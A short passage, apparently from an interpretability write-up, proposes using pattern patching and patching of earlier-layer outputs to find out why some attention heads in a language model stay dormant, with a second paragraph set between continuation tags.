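Pattern patching could separate the two causes in a real model. We would take two prompts of equal length, copy the head's attention pattern from the prompt where it is active into the prompt where it is dormant, and measure the norm of its output again. If the norm became large, the original attention pattern was keeping the head dormant; otherwise, the values were. Repeating this for many heads could show how often each cause applies.

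Even when the attention pattern determines whether a head is active, the pattern may depend on a distinction computed in an earlier layer. For example, an MLP layer may detect that the text is computer code and write this to the residual stream. The head's query then picks up this information, and the softmax opens the head's gate. To find where the distinction is computed, researchers would have to patch the outputs of earlier layers into the head's queries and keys, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.
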